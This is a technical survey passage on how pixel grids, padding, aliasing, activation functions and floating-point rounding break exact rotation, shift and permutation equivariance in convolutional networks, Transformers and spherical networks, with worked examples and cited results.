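Equivariance to quarter turns can fail on a grid for much the same reason as equivariance to one-pixel shifts. Suppose we apply max pooling with a window of two and a stride of 2 to the row 9 1 2 3 4. The windows cover (9, 1) and (2, 3), the last value is left over, and the output is 9 3. If we reverse the row, as a half turn would, the windows cover (4, 3) and (2, 1), and the 9 is left over. The output is then 4 2 instead of 3 9, the reverse of the first output.

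Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, derive the condition that prevents this. Let i be the length of the row including any padding (extra values added at the ends), k the width of the window and s the stride. The layer's windows start at 0, s, 2s and so on. If the row is reversed, the window that started at position sx now starts at i − k − sx. For this to be one of the layer's own starting positions, i − k must be a multiple of s, which gives

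(i − k) mod s = 0.

A quarter turn of a square image swaps its two axes and reverses one of them. Swapping the axes doesn't affect equivariance when the window and stride are the same along both, so the condition for a row also applies to the image. The same condition covers the other rotations in C₄, which are repeated quarter turns, and Edixhoven and colleagues prove that it also holds for reflections. Every layer must meet it, but layers with stride 1 always do.

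The padding must be the same on both sides. It then adds an even number to i, which cannot change the remainder when the stride is 2 but can when the stride is larger. For a row of 10 values with k = 3 and s = 3, the remainder is 1 without padding and 0 with one value of padding at each end.

The usual ImageNet input size, 224 by 224, violates the condition at every strided layer of a ResNet. The first convolution has k = 7, s = 2 and padding of 3 on each side, so i = 230 and i − k = 223, which is odd. The other strided layers have k = 3 and padding of 1, so i − k is odd there too.

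| Layer with stride 2 | i − k for input 224 | Output size | i − k for input 225 | Output size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 223 | 112 | 224 | 113 |
| Max pooling | 111 | 56 | 112 | 57 |
| Second stage | 55 | 28 | 56 | 29 |
| Third stage | 27 | 14 | 28 | 15 |
| Fourth stage | 13 | 7 | 14 | 8 |

Each of these five layers turns a size n into m, where m − 1 = (n − 1)/2, so n − 1 must be even at every layer. The network's input size must therefore be one more than a multiple of 32, such as 193, 225 or 257.

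*Mind the Pad* (2020) finds the same input sizes for ordinary networks. At an input size of 224, the filters use the padding on the left and top of the feature map but not on the right and bottom. Adding one row and one column of pixels removed this imbalance and raised the ImageNet accuracy of five networks by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

A 2-by-2 window with stride 2 needs an even input size, so odd sizes are not always the right choice. ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, starts with 4-by-4 filters at stride 4 and later uses 2-by-2 filters at stride 2, so with a 224-pixel input the filters fit exactly at each step. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) built a ConvNeXt with exact quarter-turn equivariance at that size. For networks on 32-by-32 images, *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) replaces strided convolutions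 with stride-1 convolutions followed by max pooling. A 2-by-2 pooling window fits a 32-pixel input exactly, unlike a 3-by-3 filter with stride 2.

### How training exploits the violation

Edixhoven and colleagues tested whether one leftover row matters by training a small network to distinguish a single image from the same image after a quarter turn, which an invariant network cannot do. The network had one group convolution with kernel size 3, stride 2 and padding 1, then pooled over positions and orientations before the final layer. It learned to separate the two perfectly when the image was 32 by 32 pixels, but the same architecture could not separate them at all when the image was 33 by 33.

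At size 32, a filter with stride 2 is centered on pixels 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 30. A quarter turn of the image reverses one axis, which swaps pixel 0 with pixel 31, so along that axis the filter lands on the pixels it previously skipped. At size 33, the centers are the even pixels from 0 to 32, and reversing the axis gives the same set.

Networks can also become less equivariant during training when the task doesn't require equivariance. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with group convolutions on ImageNet at input size 224 and tracked its equivariance error at several depths. The error fell early in training at every depth. After they lowered the learning rate at epoch 30, it fell further in most stages, but in the last stage it rose quickly and ended above its value at random initialization. They didn't normalize the error by feature magnitude, so larger activations could account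 for part of the rise.

They report the same tendency on PatchCamelyon, which would be more surprising because its tissue images have no natural upright direction. The evidence is weaker, though, because their figure caption describes a rising error in the last layer while the text describes a gradual decrease.

The effect on accuracy is clearer. They made exact and approximate versions of the same networks by changing only the input size, and trained both on the datasets in their usual orientation. The next table gives accuracy averaged over test images rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

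| Dataset | Exact | Approximate | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.3% | 58.8% | 38.6% |
| ImageNet | 72.6% | 60.0% | 48.1% |
| Flowers102 | 86.7% | 83.3% | 68.8% |
| PatchCamelyon | 87.4% | 86.7% | 82.4% |

The gap between the exact and approximate networks is largest for photographs of objects, which are mostly upright, and small for flowers and tissue, where the training images already contain many orientations. Approximate equivariance is still much better than none. But a network built from group convolutions can lose much of its accuracy on rotated photographs because its input is one pixel too narrow, for example 224 pixels wide instead of 225. A designer would probably not notice without measuring the equivariance error or testing on rotated images.

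The approximate network, whose symmetry is broken, does best on the ordinary test sets of upright images. On CIFAR-10 it scored 94.8%, against 93.4% for the exact network and 93.2% for the standard one. On CIFAR-100 the scores were 75.0%, 72.3% and 70.1%, in the same order.

The approximate network probably does better on upright photographs because orientation is useful evidence there, and an exactly invariant classifier cannot use it. Since the four-way average includes the upright images, the approximate network's accuracy on the three rotated copies of CIFAR-10 must average about 74%. The exact network therefore makes fewer mistakes overall if more than roughly 7% of the images are rotated. On CIFAR-100 the threshold is about 13%.

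This trade-off does not always arise. On upright ImageNet images, the exact and approximate networks scored 72.55% and 72.48%, though these figures have no error bars. On PatchCamelyon, the difference was well within the spread between runs. When Edixhoven and colleagues trained small networks on digits rotated to every angle, the exact and approximate versions both scored 96.9%, compared with 91.6% for a standard network. Training on all orientations apparently removed the benefit of breaking the symmetry.

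A designer can also keep the features exactly equivariant and let only the last layer use orientation. When Hölzl and colleagues trained their ConvNeXt from scratch on nine datasets, a classifier that received the features of all four orientations separately was about 5 points more accurate on average than one that received only invariant features. The more accurate classifier has a weaker guarantee, because turning an image rearranges its features in a known way but can change the predicted class.

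### Padding and absolute position

Even with a stride of 1, a convolutional network can detect where an object is in the image. A filter centered on an edge pixel extends past the image, and the network usually treats the missing values as zeros. This keeps the output the same size as the input, but it cuts off whatever the filter would have produced outside the frame.

Suppose a three-wide filter copies each pixel's right-hand neighbor, so that it moves a row of five pixels one place to the left. The row 0 0 0 0 1 becomes 0 0 0 1 0, with a maximum of 1. The row 1 0 0 0 0 becomes 0 0 0 0 0, with a maximum of 0, because its only bright pixel has moved out of the image. A network that takes the maximum over all positions therefore gives different outputs for the two rows, even though it is supposed to ignore location.

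Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, found that networks learn such filters. They placed the same image patch in the top-left or bottom-right corner of a black picture, and a network with one convolutional layer identified the corner perfectly. Deeper networks could do this even when the patch was far from the edge, since each layer passes the border effect further inward. ResNet-18 still succeeded with a 128-pixel black border around the picture. No pixel in a 224-by-224 photograph is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the border can affect the whole image.

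In another of their experiments, the network had to decide whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement, and another reversed it.

| Treatment of the border | Same positions as in training | Reversed positions |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
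| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Zero padding, filter applied wherever it touches the image | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With no padding or ordinary zero padding, the networks mostly learned the vertical position and ignored the order of the colors. Their near-perfect scores on familiar positions did not show this. In the last row, the output is larger than the input, so nothing falls outside it, but a ResNet-50 takes about 15% longer to train.

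The first row seems to contradict *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), which reports that zero padding drives networks to encode position and that leaving padding out prevents it. The two findings probably concern different things. Without padding, and with a stride of 1, each output value depends only on the pixels in its window, so the value itself carries no information about location. But fewer windows cover the pixels near an edge, so a filter can miss a pattern there that it would detect in the middle. A network that pools over all windows can then use the missing response as a clue to position.

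Circular padding fills the missing values from the opposite edge, as in the ring of eight. Convolution then treats every position the same, so it is exactly equivariant to shifts that wrap around. But the padding also makes unrelated parts of the picture neighbors, such as a red block at the right edge and a green block at the left edge. This may explain the lower score of 73.7% on a task about left and right.

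When a camera moves, part of the scene also leaves the frame and new content enters, unlike in a wrapping shift. Adaptive sampling gives 100% consistency for wrapping shifts, but when Chaman and Dokmanić used zero padding and shifted CIFAR-10 images by cropping them, their ResNet-18 had a consistency of 95.1% with adaptive sampling and 90.8% without it. Surrounding each image with enough zeros would avoid the boundary effect but would take more memory and computation.

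Zero padding preserves equivariance to quarter turns if it is equally wide on all four sides, because a quarter turn leaves the frame of zeros unchanged. A ResNet built from group convolutions can thus be exactly invariant to quarter turns at input size 225 and still respond to absolute position. Edixhoven and colleagues nevertheless found that padding strongly affected how well their networks generalized to unseen rotations, and they had no explanation for this.

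Preserving wrapping shifts and preserving quarter turns can require different input sizes. At stride 2, the 3-by-3 filters of a ResNet need an odd input size to preserve quarter turns. Adaptive sampling isn't exact for wrapping shifts at odd sizes, because a ring with an odd number of positions can't be divided into two equal sets of alternating positions. Both symmetries can hold on an even-sized grid if the layer computes a value at every pixel and then chooses among the four candidate subgrids by their sums of squares. A quarter turn of an even-sized grid swaps the candidates and turns each one, which leaves their sums of squares unchanged. This method computes four times as many values as it keeps.

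## Rotations and shifts that fall between grid points

A turn of 10 degrees or a shift of half a pixel moves an image's values to points between the pixels, so a program has to interpolate to get values at the pixel positions. The interpolation method partly determines whether a network can be exactly equivariant to such transformations.

The simplest way to shift values between grid points is to average neighboring values. On a ring of eight, a half-place shift to the right turns 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 into 0 0 0 ½ ½ 0 0 0. A second half-place shift gives 0 0 0 ¼ ½ ¼ 0 0, but shifting the original by one whole place gives 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0. Two half shifts don't add up to a whole one, so these operations don't form a group action and the guarantee cannot apply to them.

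### The highest frequency a grid can hold

A better method treats the samples as points on a smooth curve, shifts the curve, and reads off its new values at the grid positions. But many curves pass through the same points. On a ring of eight samples, the wave cos(2π·5n/8), which completes five cycles around the ring, has the same values at n = 0 to 7 as cos(2π·3n/8), which completes three. The usual solution is to assume that the curve contains only waves below the Nyquist frequency, which is half the number of samples, or four cycles here. The samples then determine the curve completely. A wave above the Nyquist frequency looks like a slower wave on the grid, an effect called aliasing.

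Under this rule, two half shifts do equal one whole shift. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) treats the continuous curve as the real signal and the stored values as an encoding of it. A convolution adds up weighted, shifted copies of the curve and creates no new frequencies, so it commutes with fractional shifts as well as whole ones.

Rotations are harder to handle than shifts. The highest frequency a square grid can hold is about 1.41 times as high along its diagonals as along its rows. Turning the picture by 45 degrees would align the fastest diagonal waves with the rows, where their frequency exceeds the limit. Karras and colleagues therefore keep only the frequencies inside a disc, which looks the same after any turn. Filters have a similar problem. The outer positions of a 3-by-3 filter lie at distances of 1 and 1.41 from its center,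 so a 45-degree turn doesn't map them onto each other. A square picture also loses its corners when it turns. A network on a pixel grid can therefore only approximate equivariance to the full set of rotations.

### How a nonlinearity creates higher frequencies

An activation function acts on each stored value separately. This preserves the symmetry when a transformation only rearranges the values, but not when it shifts them by half a sample. Suppose the activation function squares each value, and the input is the wave cos(2π·3n/8) on eight samples. Shifting the wave half a sample to the right gives cos(2π·3(n − ½)/8), which is 0.38 at n = 0, and squaring that gives 0.15.

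In the other order, squaring the original samples gives 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, and then the same four again. The curve below the Nyquist frequency that passes through these points is ½ + ½cos(2π·2n/8). Shifting it half a sample to the right gives 0.85 at n = 0. The two orders disagree everywhere:

| Order of operations | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by half a sample, then square | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
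| Square, then shift by half a sample | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The relative equivariance error is about 1.15, so the mistake is larger than the output.

Squaring a wave doubles its frequency, because cos²θ = ½ + ½cos 2θ. On a grid of eight samples, squaring a wave with three cycles gives one with six, which is above the limit of four, so it behaves like a wave with 6 − 8 = −2 cycles. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) show in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* that this aliasing makes a shift move a wave by the wrong distance. Here, the shift moves the wave −2/6 of the proper distance, which is a third as far and in the opposite direction.

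A polynomial of degree d multiplies the highest frequency in its input by at most d, but ReLU has no such limit. Applied to a sine wave, ReLU also produces waves at every even multiple of its frequency, which get weaker as the frequency rises.

### Filtering before subsampling

Subsampling lowers the Nyquist frequency. If a layer keeps every second value of the ring of eight, four samples remain, and a wave with three cycles looks like a wave with one. Anti-aliased subsampling first applies a low-pass filter, which removes the waves that the coarser grid can't represent. With an ideal filter, this step commutes with every shift of the underlying curve, including fractional shifts. The next activation function can break this property, which is why, in the earlier example with four values, blurring made the sums equal but ReLU made them differ again.

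Karras and colleagues applied this analysis to StyleGAN2, a network that generates pictures of faces. When the generated head moved, details such as hair and fur stayed at the same pixel positions. They traced this to aliasing, which the network amplified over several scales even when it was slight. To fix this, they used much stronger filters and applied each activation function on a temporarily finer grid. They tested translation with shifts of whole output pixels, which are fractions of a pixel in the generator's coarser layers.

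In the version designed for both shifts and rotations, the typical difference between shifting the input and shifting the output was about 0.001 on a color scale from −1 to 1. For rotations it was about 0.02. Without the temporarily finer grid, the shift error was about 22 times as large. Making the grid four times as fine, instead of twice as fine, reduced the error by a further factor of 2.4 but took 2.3 times as long. With ReLU-like activations, a finer grid reduces the error but never makes it zero.

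*Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-Aliasing* (Rahman and Yeh, 2025) extends low-pass filtering to signals on any finite group, such as a filter's responses at eight orientations. Suppose those responses are 2, 1.71, 1, 0.29, 0, 0.29, 1, 1.71, which form a single slow wave. Keeping every second response gives 2, 1, 0, 1. If the input is first rotated by 45 degrees, the same step gives 1.71, 1.71, 0.29, 0.29, which are exactly the values of the wave through 2, 1, 0, 1 after shifting it by half a sample. No information is lost because four samples are enough to represent a wave this slow.

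Subsampling a general group is difficult because "every second element" has no obvious meaning. Rahman and Yeh start from a set of generators, the transformations whose combinations produce the whole group. They replace one generator with its square and keep every element that the new set produces. In the eight-element group of quarter turns and reflections, replacing the quarter turn with a half turn leaves four elements. Their Subgroup Sampling Theorem gives a condition under which the values at the kept elements determine the discarded values, and their filter enforces this condition without breaking equivariance. The guarantee covers only the subsampling step and only transformations in the finite group, so it does not cover turns by other angles or aliasing created by a later activation function.

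### Activations that don't alias

In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) remove this remaining aliasing by using polynomials as activation functions. For a polynomial of degree d, their layer resamples the curve on a grid (d + 1)/2 times as fine, applies the polynomial, filters out the frequencies that the original grid can't represent, and returns to the original grid.

For squaring, the layer increases the ring from eight samples to twelve. The wave from the example then has the values 1, 0, −1, 0, repeated three times, and its squares alternate between 1 and 0. The filter leaves 0.5 everywhere. If the wave is first shifted by half the original sample spacing, the squares alternate between 0.15 and 0.85, and the filter again leaves 0.5. Shifting before or after the layer now gives the same result, though the layer has discarded the six-cycle wave that squaring created.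 Twelve samples are enough because a wave with up to eight cycles can only look like a wave with four or more, which the filter removes.

They rebuilt a ConvNeXt image classifier this way, with learned polynomials of degree 2. They also had to change its normalization layers, because the original layers rescale each pixel by a different factor, which is another pointwise nonlinearity.

*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) applies the same idea to a vision Transformer. Ordinary attention compares every pair of positions and applies a nonlinear function to the scores, which causes aliasing. The model instead compares pairs of channels by summing their product over all positions. This sum doesn't change when both channels shift together, even by a fraction of a sample. In the example, the half-sample shift changes individual squares, but the eight squares add up to 4 before and after.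 The network can therefore apply any function to these sums without breaking the symmetry.

The next table gives ImageNet results for the convolutional network and the larger of two Transformers, under shifts that wrap around the image edges. The adaptive versions choose their sampling positions from the signal, as Chaman and Dokmanić proposed. The last column is the share of images that a network classifies correctly at every shift on a half-pixel grid.

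| Network | Accuracy | Same class after a whole-pixel shift | Same class after a half-pixel shift | Correct at every half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ordinary | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% | 73.7% |
| ConvNeXt, adaptive | 82.1% | 100.0% | 93.2% | 79.7% |
| ConvNeXt, alias-free with polynomials | 81.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 81.0% |
| Transformer, ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 71.3% |
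| Transformer, adaptive | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 78.2% |
| Transformer, alias-free with GELU | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.1% |

Adaptive sampling handles whole-pixel shifts perfectly but helps much less with half-pixel shifts because it does not reduce aliasing. On another set of fractional shifts of up to one pixel, the adaptive ConvNeXt was correct at every shift for 76.3% of the images, compared with 77.8% for the ordinary ConvNeXt.

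The alias-free Transformer falls short of 100% because it keeps GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Michaeli and Soudry found that replacing GELU with polynomials made the model much less accurate. In the convolutional network, Michaeli and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to the new normalization layers rather than to the polynomials. This network also took 418 hours to train instead of 84, and more than six times as long to process each image.

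The network's guarantee covers only shifts that wrap around the edges and images sampled with an ideal filter. When Michaeli and colleagues moved the cropping window across larger photographs, so that some content left the frame, the network's predictions could change. It still did better than the others, and at the largest shifts it led the ordinary network by 2.9 points and the adaptive one by 2 points. In the setting it covers, the guarantee held on corrupted images, while the other networks lost more accuracy to shifts as the corruption worsened.

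### Blur filters with a bound on the error

*Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (Rahman, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the designer choose how much equivariance error a linear layer may have. For a continuous symmetry, a matrix describes how fast the input changes as the transformation begins, and its singular values give the speed along different directions. The method keeps only the parts of the layer's weights that lie along directions with singular values below a cutoff b. For shifts, the directions are waves and the singular values are their frequencies, so the method becomes ordinary blurring.

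They prove that the error of a layer meant to be invariant, divided by the sizes of its weights and input, is at most

b · r · √n + ε,

where n is the number of independent ways to transform the input, r measures how far the group extends, and ε is the remainder of a first-order approximation. For rotations of the plane, n = 1 and r = π. The method works on pretrained networks, and they report that it improved accuracy on ImageNet while reducing equivariance error.

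The bound is loose for large rotations. If rotations act on the input exactly, the scaled error of such a layer cannot exceed 2 and the singular values are whole numbers. The bound therefore adds information only when b is below about 0.64, and a cutoff that low leaves only weights that are already invariant. The same reasoning is more useful for small rotations. A component with k cycles per full turn changes by at most k times the angle in radians, so a 5-degree turn changes a two-cycle component by at most 17% of its size. The proof covers single linear layers but not the activation functions between them.

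### Measuring the error layer by layer

The Lie derivative measures how fast a model's output departs from equivariance at the start of a transformation. To compute it for rotation, one rotates the input by a small angle t, runs the model, rotates the output back if it is an image, and takes the slope of the result at t = 0. For the straight-line rule in the earlier example, the score x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 0) becomes cos t + sin t, whose slope at t = 0 is 1. Rotation doesn't change the distance from the origin, so its slope is 0.

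If the slope is zero at every input, the model is equivariant to every transformation reachable by continuous movement. A small average slope over a set of photographs shows only that slight transformations of those photographs change the output little. For example, the score x₁ + x₂ has zero slope under rotation at (0.71, 0.71), but a half turn changes its sign.

Gruver and colleagues used the measure because it obeys the chain rule, which let them split a network's error into contributions from its layers. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from subsampling and activation functions. In vision Transformers, the largest part came from the first layer, which cuts the image into patches and is in effect a convolution with a large stride. The rest was spread evenly over the other nonlinear layers. In a ResNet-50, each layer's share was nearly the same for shifts, rotations and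 changes of scale, which suggests that aliasing is the common cause. A test that uses only whole-pixel shifts misses the activation functions' contribution.

They then measured 410 trained image classifiers. More accurate models had lower equivariance error. At equal accuracy, they found no significant difference between convolutional networks and Transformers, and after training the Transformers were often more equivariant. Blurring before subsampling reduced the equivariance error of a ResNet-50, but larger models, more data and better training methods reduced it more. The convolutional networks were ordinary ones with all the sources of aliasing described above, so the finding doesn't apply to exactly equivariant networks.

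The error they measured was also larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on medical images unlike those in the training data. It grew about as much for convolutional networks as for Transformers. In another test, they took a Transformer pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned it on digits rotated to every angle. It misclassified 1.14% of the test digits, against 2.28% for an early group-convolution network and 0.68% for the best steerable one. Because training included every angle, this result doesn't show how the Transformer would do on unseen rotations.

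### Networks with a finite set of angles

Many rotation-equivariant networks use n equally spaced angles. On an ideal domain, such as a continuous plane or a cloud of points, they can be exactly equivariant to those n rotations. On a pixel grid, Luu and colleagues measured that an eight-angle network is only approximately equivariant to 45-degree rotations.

The construction does not guarantee invariance to rotations between the n angles. If θ is the direction of an edge, the function cos 8θ is exactly invariant to turns of 45 degrees, but a turn of 22.5 degrees can change it from 1 to −1. If the output of a model invariant to eight evenly spaced rotations changes by at most c per degree, rotating the input by any angle changes the output by at most 22.5c. Using sixteen angles halves this bound, but the architecture does not ensure that c is small.

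Aliasing also causes errors at rotations between the sampled angles. An orientation channel stores n samples around a circle, and an activation function creates frequencies that n samples can't represent. Franzen and Wand (2021), in *Nonlinearities in Steerable SO(2)-Equivariant CNNs*, instead store each feature as waves over the angle, up to a highest frequency K, and convert to samples only to apply the activation function. A polynomial of degree D produces frequencies up to DK, so 2DK + 1 equally spaced angles are enough to compute the result exactly. Squaring a feature with K = 3, for example, takes 13 angles. The layer then discards the frequencies above its limit and is equivariant to every rotation, including those between the 13 angles.

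For ReLU the method is approximate, but Franzen and Wand found that the error fell exponentially as they added samples. On rotated digits and 3D shapes, accuracy with ReLU matched the best published results, while low-degree polynomials were slightly less accurate.

*EquiVLA* (2026) tests an eight-angle design in a robot controller, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It runs a frozen, pretrained vision Transformer on eight rotated copies of the overhead image, moves each patch's features back to the patch's original position, and averages them. A second network, exactly equivariant to the eight rotations, computes the movements.

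The step that moves the patches back is exact only for quarter turns. After a 45-degree turn, most patch centers fall between grid positions, and the system assigns each one to the nearest patch. Rounding after each of two turns can then give a different patch from rounding once after the combined turn, just as two half shifts computed by averaging don't equal one whole shift. On a 16-by-16 grid, the two results differ for up to 80 of the 256 patches. The measured equivariance error was still only 0.28, compared with 7.75 for the original model.

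On the standard tasks of the LIBERO simulation benchmark, the full system succeeded in 92.6% of attempts, compared with 78.1% for the original model. Replacing only the movement network gave 91.0%. With four, eight and sixteen angles, the system succeeded in 91.6%, 92.6% and 94.3% of attempts, while the time per step rose from 161 to 243 milliseconds, compared with 64 milliseconds for the original model. These tests used the benchmark's usual scenes, so they don't show how more angles affect performance on unseen rotations.

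A separate experiment rotated the objects and the robot's hand by up to 25 degrees either way, in steps of 5 degrees.

| Rotation of the scene | Original model | Equivariant movement network only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| +10 degrees | 25.0% | 56.6% | 54.4% |
| Average over all 11 angles | 33.0% | 40.3% | 43.7% |

Beyond 15 degrees in either direction, all three models lost most of their success. The only multiple of 45 degrees in the test was zero, so the eight-angle symmetry guaranteed nothing at the other ten angles. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of this gap, because the camera views stayed unchanged while the scene turned, so the inputs weren't exact rotated copies of familiar ones. *EquiVLA* attributes the drop to the narrow range of orientations in the training data and the camera's slight tilt. Comparing turns of 45 and 22.5 degrees,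 with the overhead image rotated to match, would separate these explanations from the effect of the missing angles.

### Functions on a sphere

Steerable networks for molecules store features of degree 0 up to a maximum L. One can read the resulting (L + 1)² numbers as a function on the sphere, with one value for each direction. The degree acts as a frequency. A rotation mixes components within a degree but never across degrees, so discarding every degree above L is exactly equivariant, although it loses detail.

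Applying an activation function can break the symmetry. Gates avoid the problem, but they use only the degree-0 features to decide how much to shrink the others. *EquiformerV2* (2023) describes an alternative that uses every degree. The layer treats the features as a function on the sphere, evaluates it at a set of points, applies the activation function to each value, and converts the results back into features up to degree L. The activation function creates degrees above L, and some of this new detail aliases into the features that the layer keeps. The resulting error depends on the input's orientation because a general rotation doesn't map a finite set of points onto itself.

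The error can be large. *Efficient Generalized Spherical CNNs* (2020) reports a relative equivariance error of about 0.0000004 for a convolution on the sphere and 0.34 for a pointwise ReLU. For signals defined on all 3D rotations, the ReLU's error was 0.37, and it fell to 0.10 with twice as many samples and to 0.01 with eight times as many.

Smoother activation functions need fewer points. With SiLU, another smooth relative of ReLU, *Reducing SO(3) Convolutions to SO(2) for Efficient Equivariant GNNs* (2023) measured an error of 1.5% on a grid of size 14 and 0.2% on a grid of size 18, where the remaining error came from low-precision arithmetic. *Spherical Channels for Modeling Atomic Interactions* (2022) found that a resolution of at least 2(L + 1) was enough for approximate equivariance in practice.

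Beyond some point, adding sample points makes a network more symmetric but barely improves its predictions. In *Equivariant Spherical Transformer for Efficient Molecular Modeling* (2025), a network with 128 sample points had an equivariance error of about 0.00001. Using 512 points changed its prediction error by less than 1% but raised peak memory from 2.5 to 12.1 gigabytes. Small symmetry errors can still matter in simulations that run for many steps. *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025) warns that sampling errors also break energy conservation, so its model uses gates.

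Polynomials again allow an exact result from a finite number of points. The product of two functions of degree L has degree at most 2L, and it can be converted back without error using a suitable set of weighted points. *DPA4* (2026) uses such a set, called a Lebedev rule, and reports an equivariance error at the level of rounding error.

Layers that multiply functions on the sphere can't compute the cross product of two arrows a and b, which is the arrow perpendicular to both. If the arrows are stored as the functions a·r and b·r of the direction r, the product (a·r)(b·r) stays the same when a and b are swapped, but the cross product changes sign. Stacking more layers doesn't help. The network also can't compute the signed volume spanned by three arrows, which distinguishes a molecule from its mirror image. *DPA4* restores these quantities by letting each function also depend on a twist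 about r, which takes modestly more computation.

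## Rounding error and the order of arithmetic

A computer running an exactly equivariant network rounds almost every number it calculates. Reordering a list or turning an image changes the order in which the program adds terms, and because of the rounding, a different order can produce a different total. Even a network without any grid problems therefore has a small equivariance error, and the size of that error depends mostly on the number format.

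### Why the order of a sum matters

The standard 32-bit format, FP32, works like scientific notation in base 2. It stores a sign, an exponent and 23 binary digits after the leading 1, which gives about seven significant decimal digits. The gap between neighboring numbers is about 0.00000012 just above 1 and doubles at every power of two, so near 100 million it is 8. After each addition, the computer rounds the exact sum to the nearest number in the format. If two are equally near, it takes the one whose last binary digit is 0.

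Adding 1 to 10⁸ therefore gives 10⁸ again, and

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

Both calculations add 10⁸, 1 and −10⁸, but in different orders. Rounded addition is commutative, because a + b and b + a have the same exact sum before rounding. But it isn't associative, so grouping the terms differently can change the result. The sum over a set in *Deep Sets* is permutation-invariant in exact arithmetic, but a program that adds the codes in list order can return different totals for different orderings. The same can happen in a message-passing network that adds up messages from an atom's neighbors.

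Sorting the terms before adding them restores the symmetry, because every ordering of the same terms then gives the same total. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (2025) defines such a sum for attention networks on graphs, where rounding can otherwise make the output depend on how the nodes are numbered. The total can still be wrong, as in the example, where the sorted terms −10⁸, 1, 10⁸ always add up to 0 instead of 1.

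Rotating an image by a quarter turn only moves its pixel values, so only the order of the network's sums changes. Rotating a molecule by 30 degrees also rounds its coordinates, because FP32 cannot represent the cosine of 30 degrees exactly. The rotated input is therefore slightly off the orbit before it enters the network.

Large shifts cause larger rounding errors. Near 1,000,000, adjacent FP32 numbers are 1/16 apart. Shifting a water molecule by 1,000,000 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) can therefore change an oxygen–hydrogen distance of 0.96 along the shifted axis to 0.9375 or 1. A network that uses only differences between positions is translation-invariant in exact arithmetic, but it cannot recover digits already lost to rounding. Subtracting the center in 64-bit arithmetic before converting to FP32 avoids the problem.

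### Transformers that can read the order of their input

A Transformer updates each token, or element of its input sequence, using a weighted sum over all the tokens. Many Transformers also receive a positional encoding, which marks each token's place. Without one, a Transformer is permutation-equivariant in exact arithmetic, meaning that reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. Park, Park and Hwang (2026) prove in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* that, with rounding, this property is guaranteed only for swapping the first two tokens.

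The proof relies on these Transformers adding from left to right, as ((x₁ + x₂) + x₃) + x₄ and so on. Swapping x₁ and x₂ cannot change the total, because each addition is commutative. For every other reordering, there is a Transformer that is not equivariant to it.

A second theorem shows that some floating-point Transformer without positional encoding can exactly compute any given function on sequences of distinct tokens whose value stays the same when the first two tokens are swapped, even if the value depends on the rest of the order. For example, one such Transformer could output 1 if a particular token comes last in a sequence of three or more, and 0 otherwise.

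The theorem assumes that every parameter and operation uses the same floating-point format, that sums run from left to right, and that the network can be as large as needed. The format needs at least two binary digits after the leading 1 and a wide enough range of exponents, which most practical formats have. The tokens must be distinct because identical tokens receive identical outputs, with or without rounding.

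The construction relies on a sum of three numbers whose rounded result depends on which is added last. In a floating-point format with three binary digits after the leading 1, numbers are 0.125 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.25 apart between 2 and 4. Suppose one token contributes 1.125 to a sum and two others contribute 1.25 each.

| Order of the terms | First two added | After rounding | Third added | After rounding |
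|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.125, 1.25, 1.25 | 2.375 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 1.25, 1.125, 1.25 | 2.375 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 1.25, 1.25, 1.125 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.625 | 3.5 |

The exact total is 3.625 in every order. The rounded total is 3.5 only when the token that contributes 1.125 comes last, so that token's position can be partly determined from the total. The same effect can occur in the last digits of longer formats.

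Knowing which token comes last in every group of three determines the whole sequence except for the order of the first two tokens. Suppose the tokens are A, B, C and D. If D is last in every group that contains it, and C is last among A, B and C, then the sequence is either A B C D or B A C D. Later layers can use this information to compute any output the function requires.

Park and colleagues show what a network can represent, constructing the weights directly without training. Their basic construction has separate features for every possible group of three token values, and with one FP32 number per token there are about 10²⁸ such groups. A narrower network can do the same job if it is much deeper. The information about order also sits in the last digit of a sum, so training would have to amplify it millions of times before it could affect an answer. The theorem gives no reason to expect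 ordinary training to do that. A Transformer trained on unordered data is more likely to depend on order by an amount too small to notice.

Swapping the first two tokens is guaranteed to leave the sums exactly unchanged only because the terms are added from left to right. Graphics processors (GPUs) often add terms in parallel, for example as (x₁ + x₃) + (x₂ + x₄). In that order, swapping x₁ and x₂ can change the rounded total, but swapping x₁ and x₃ cannot.

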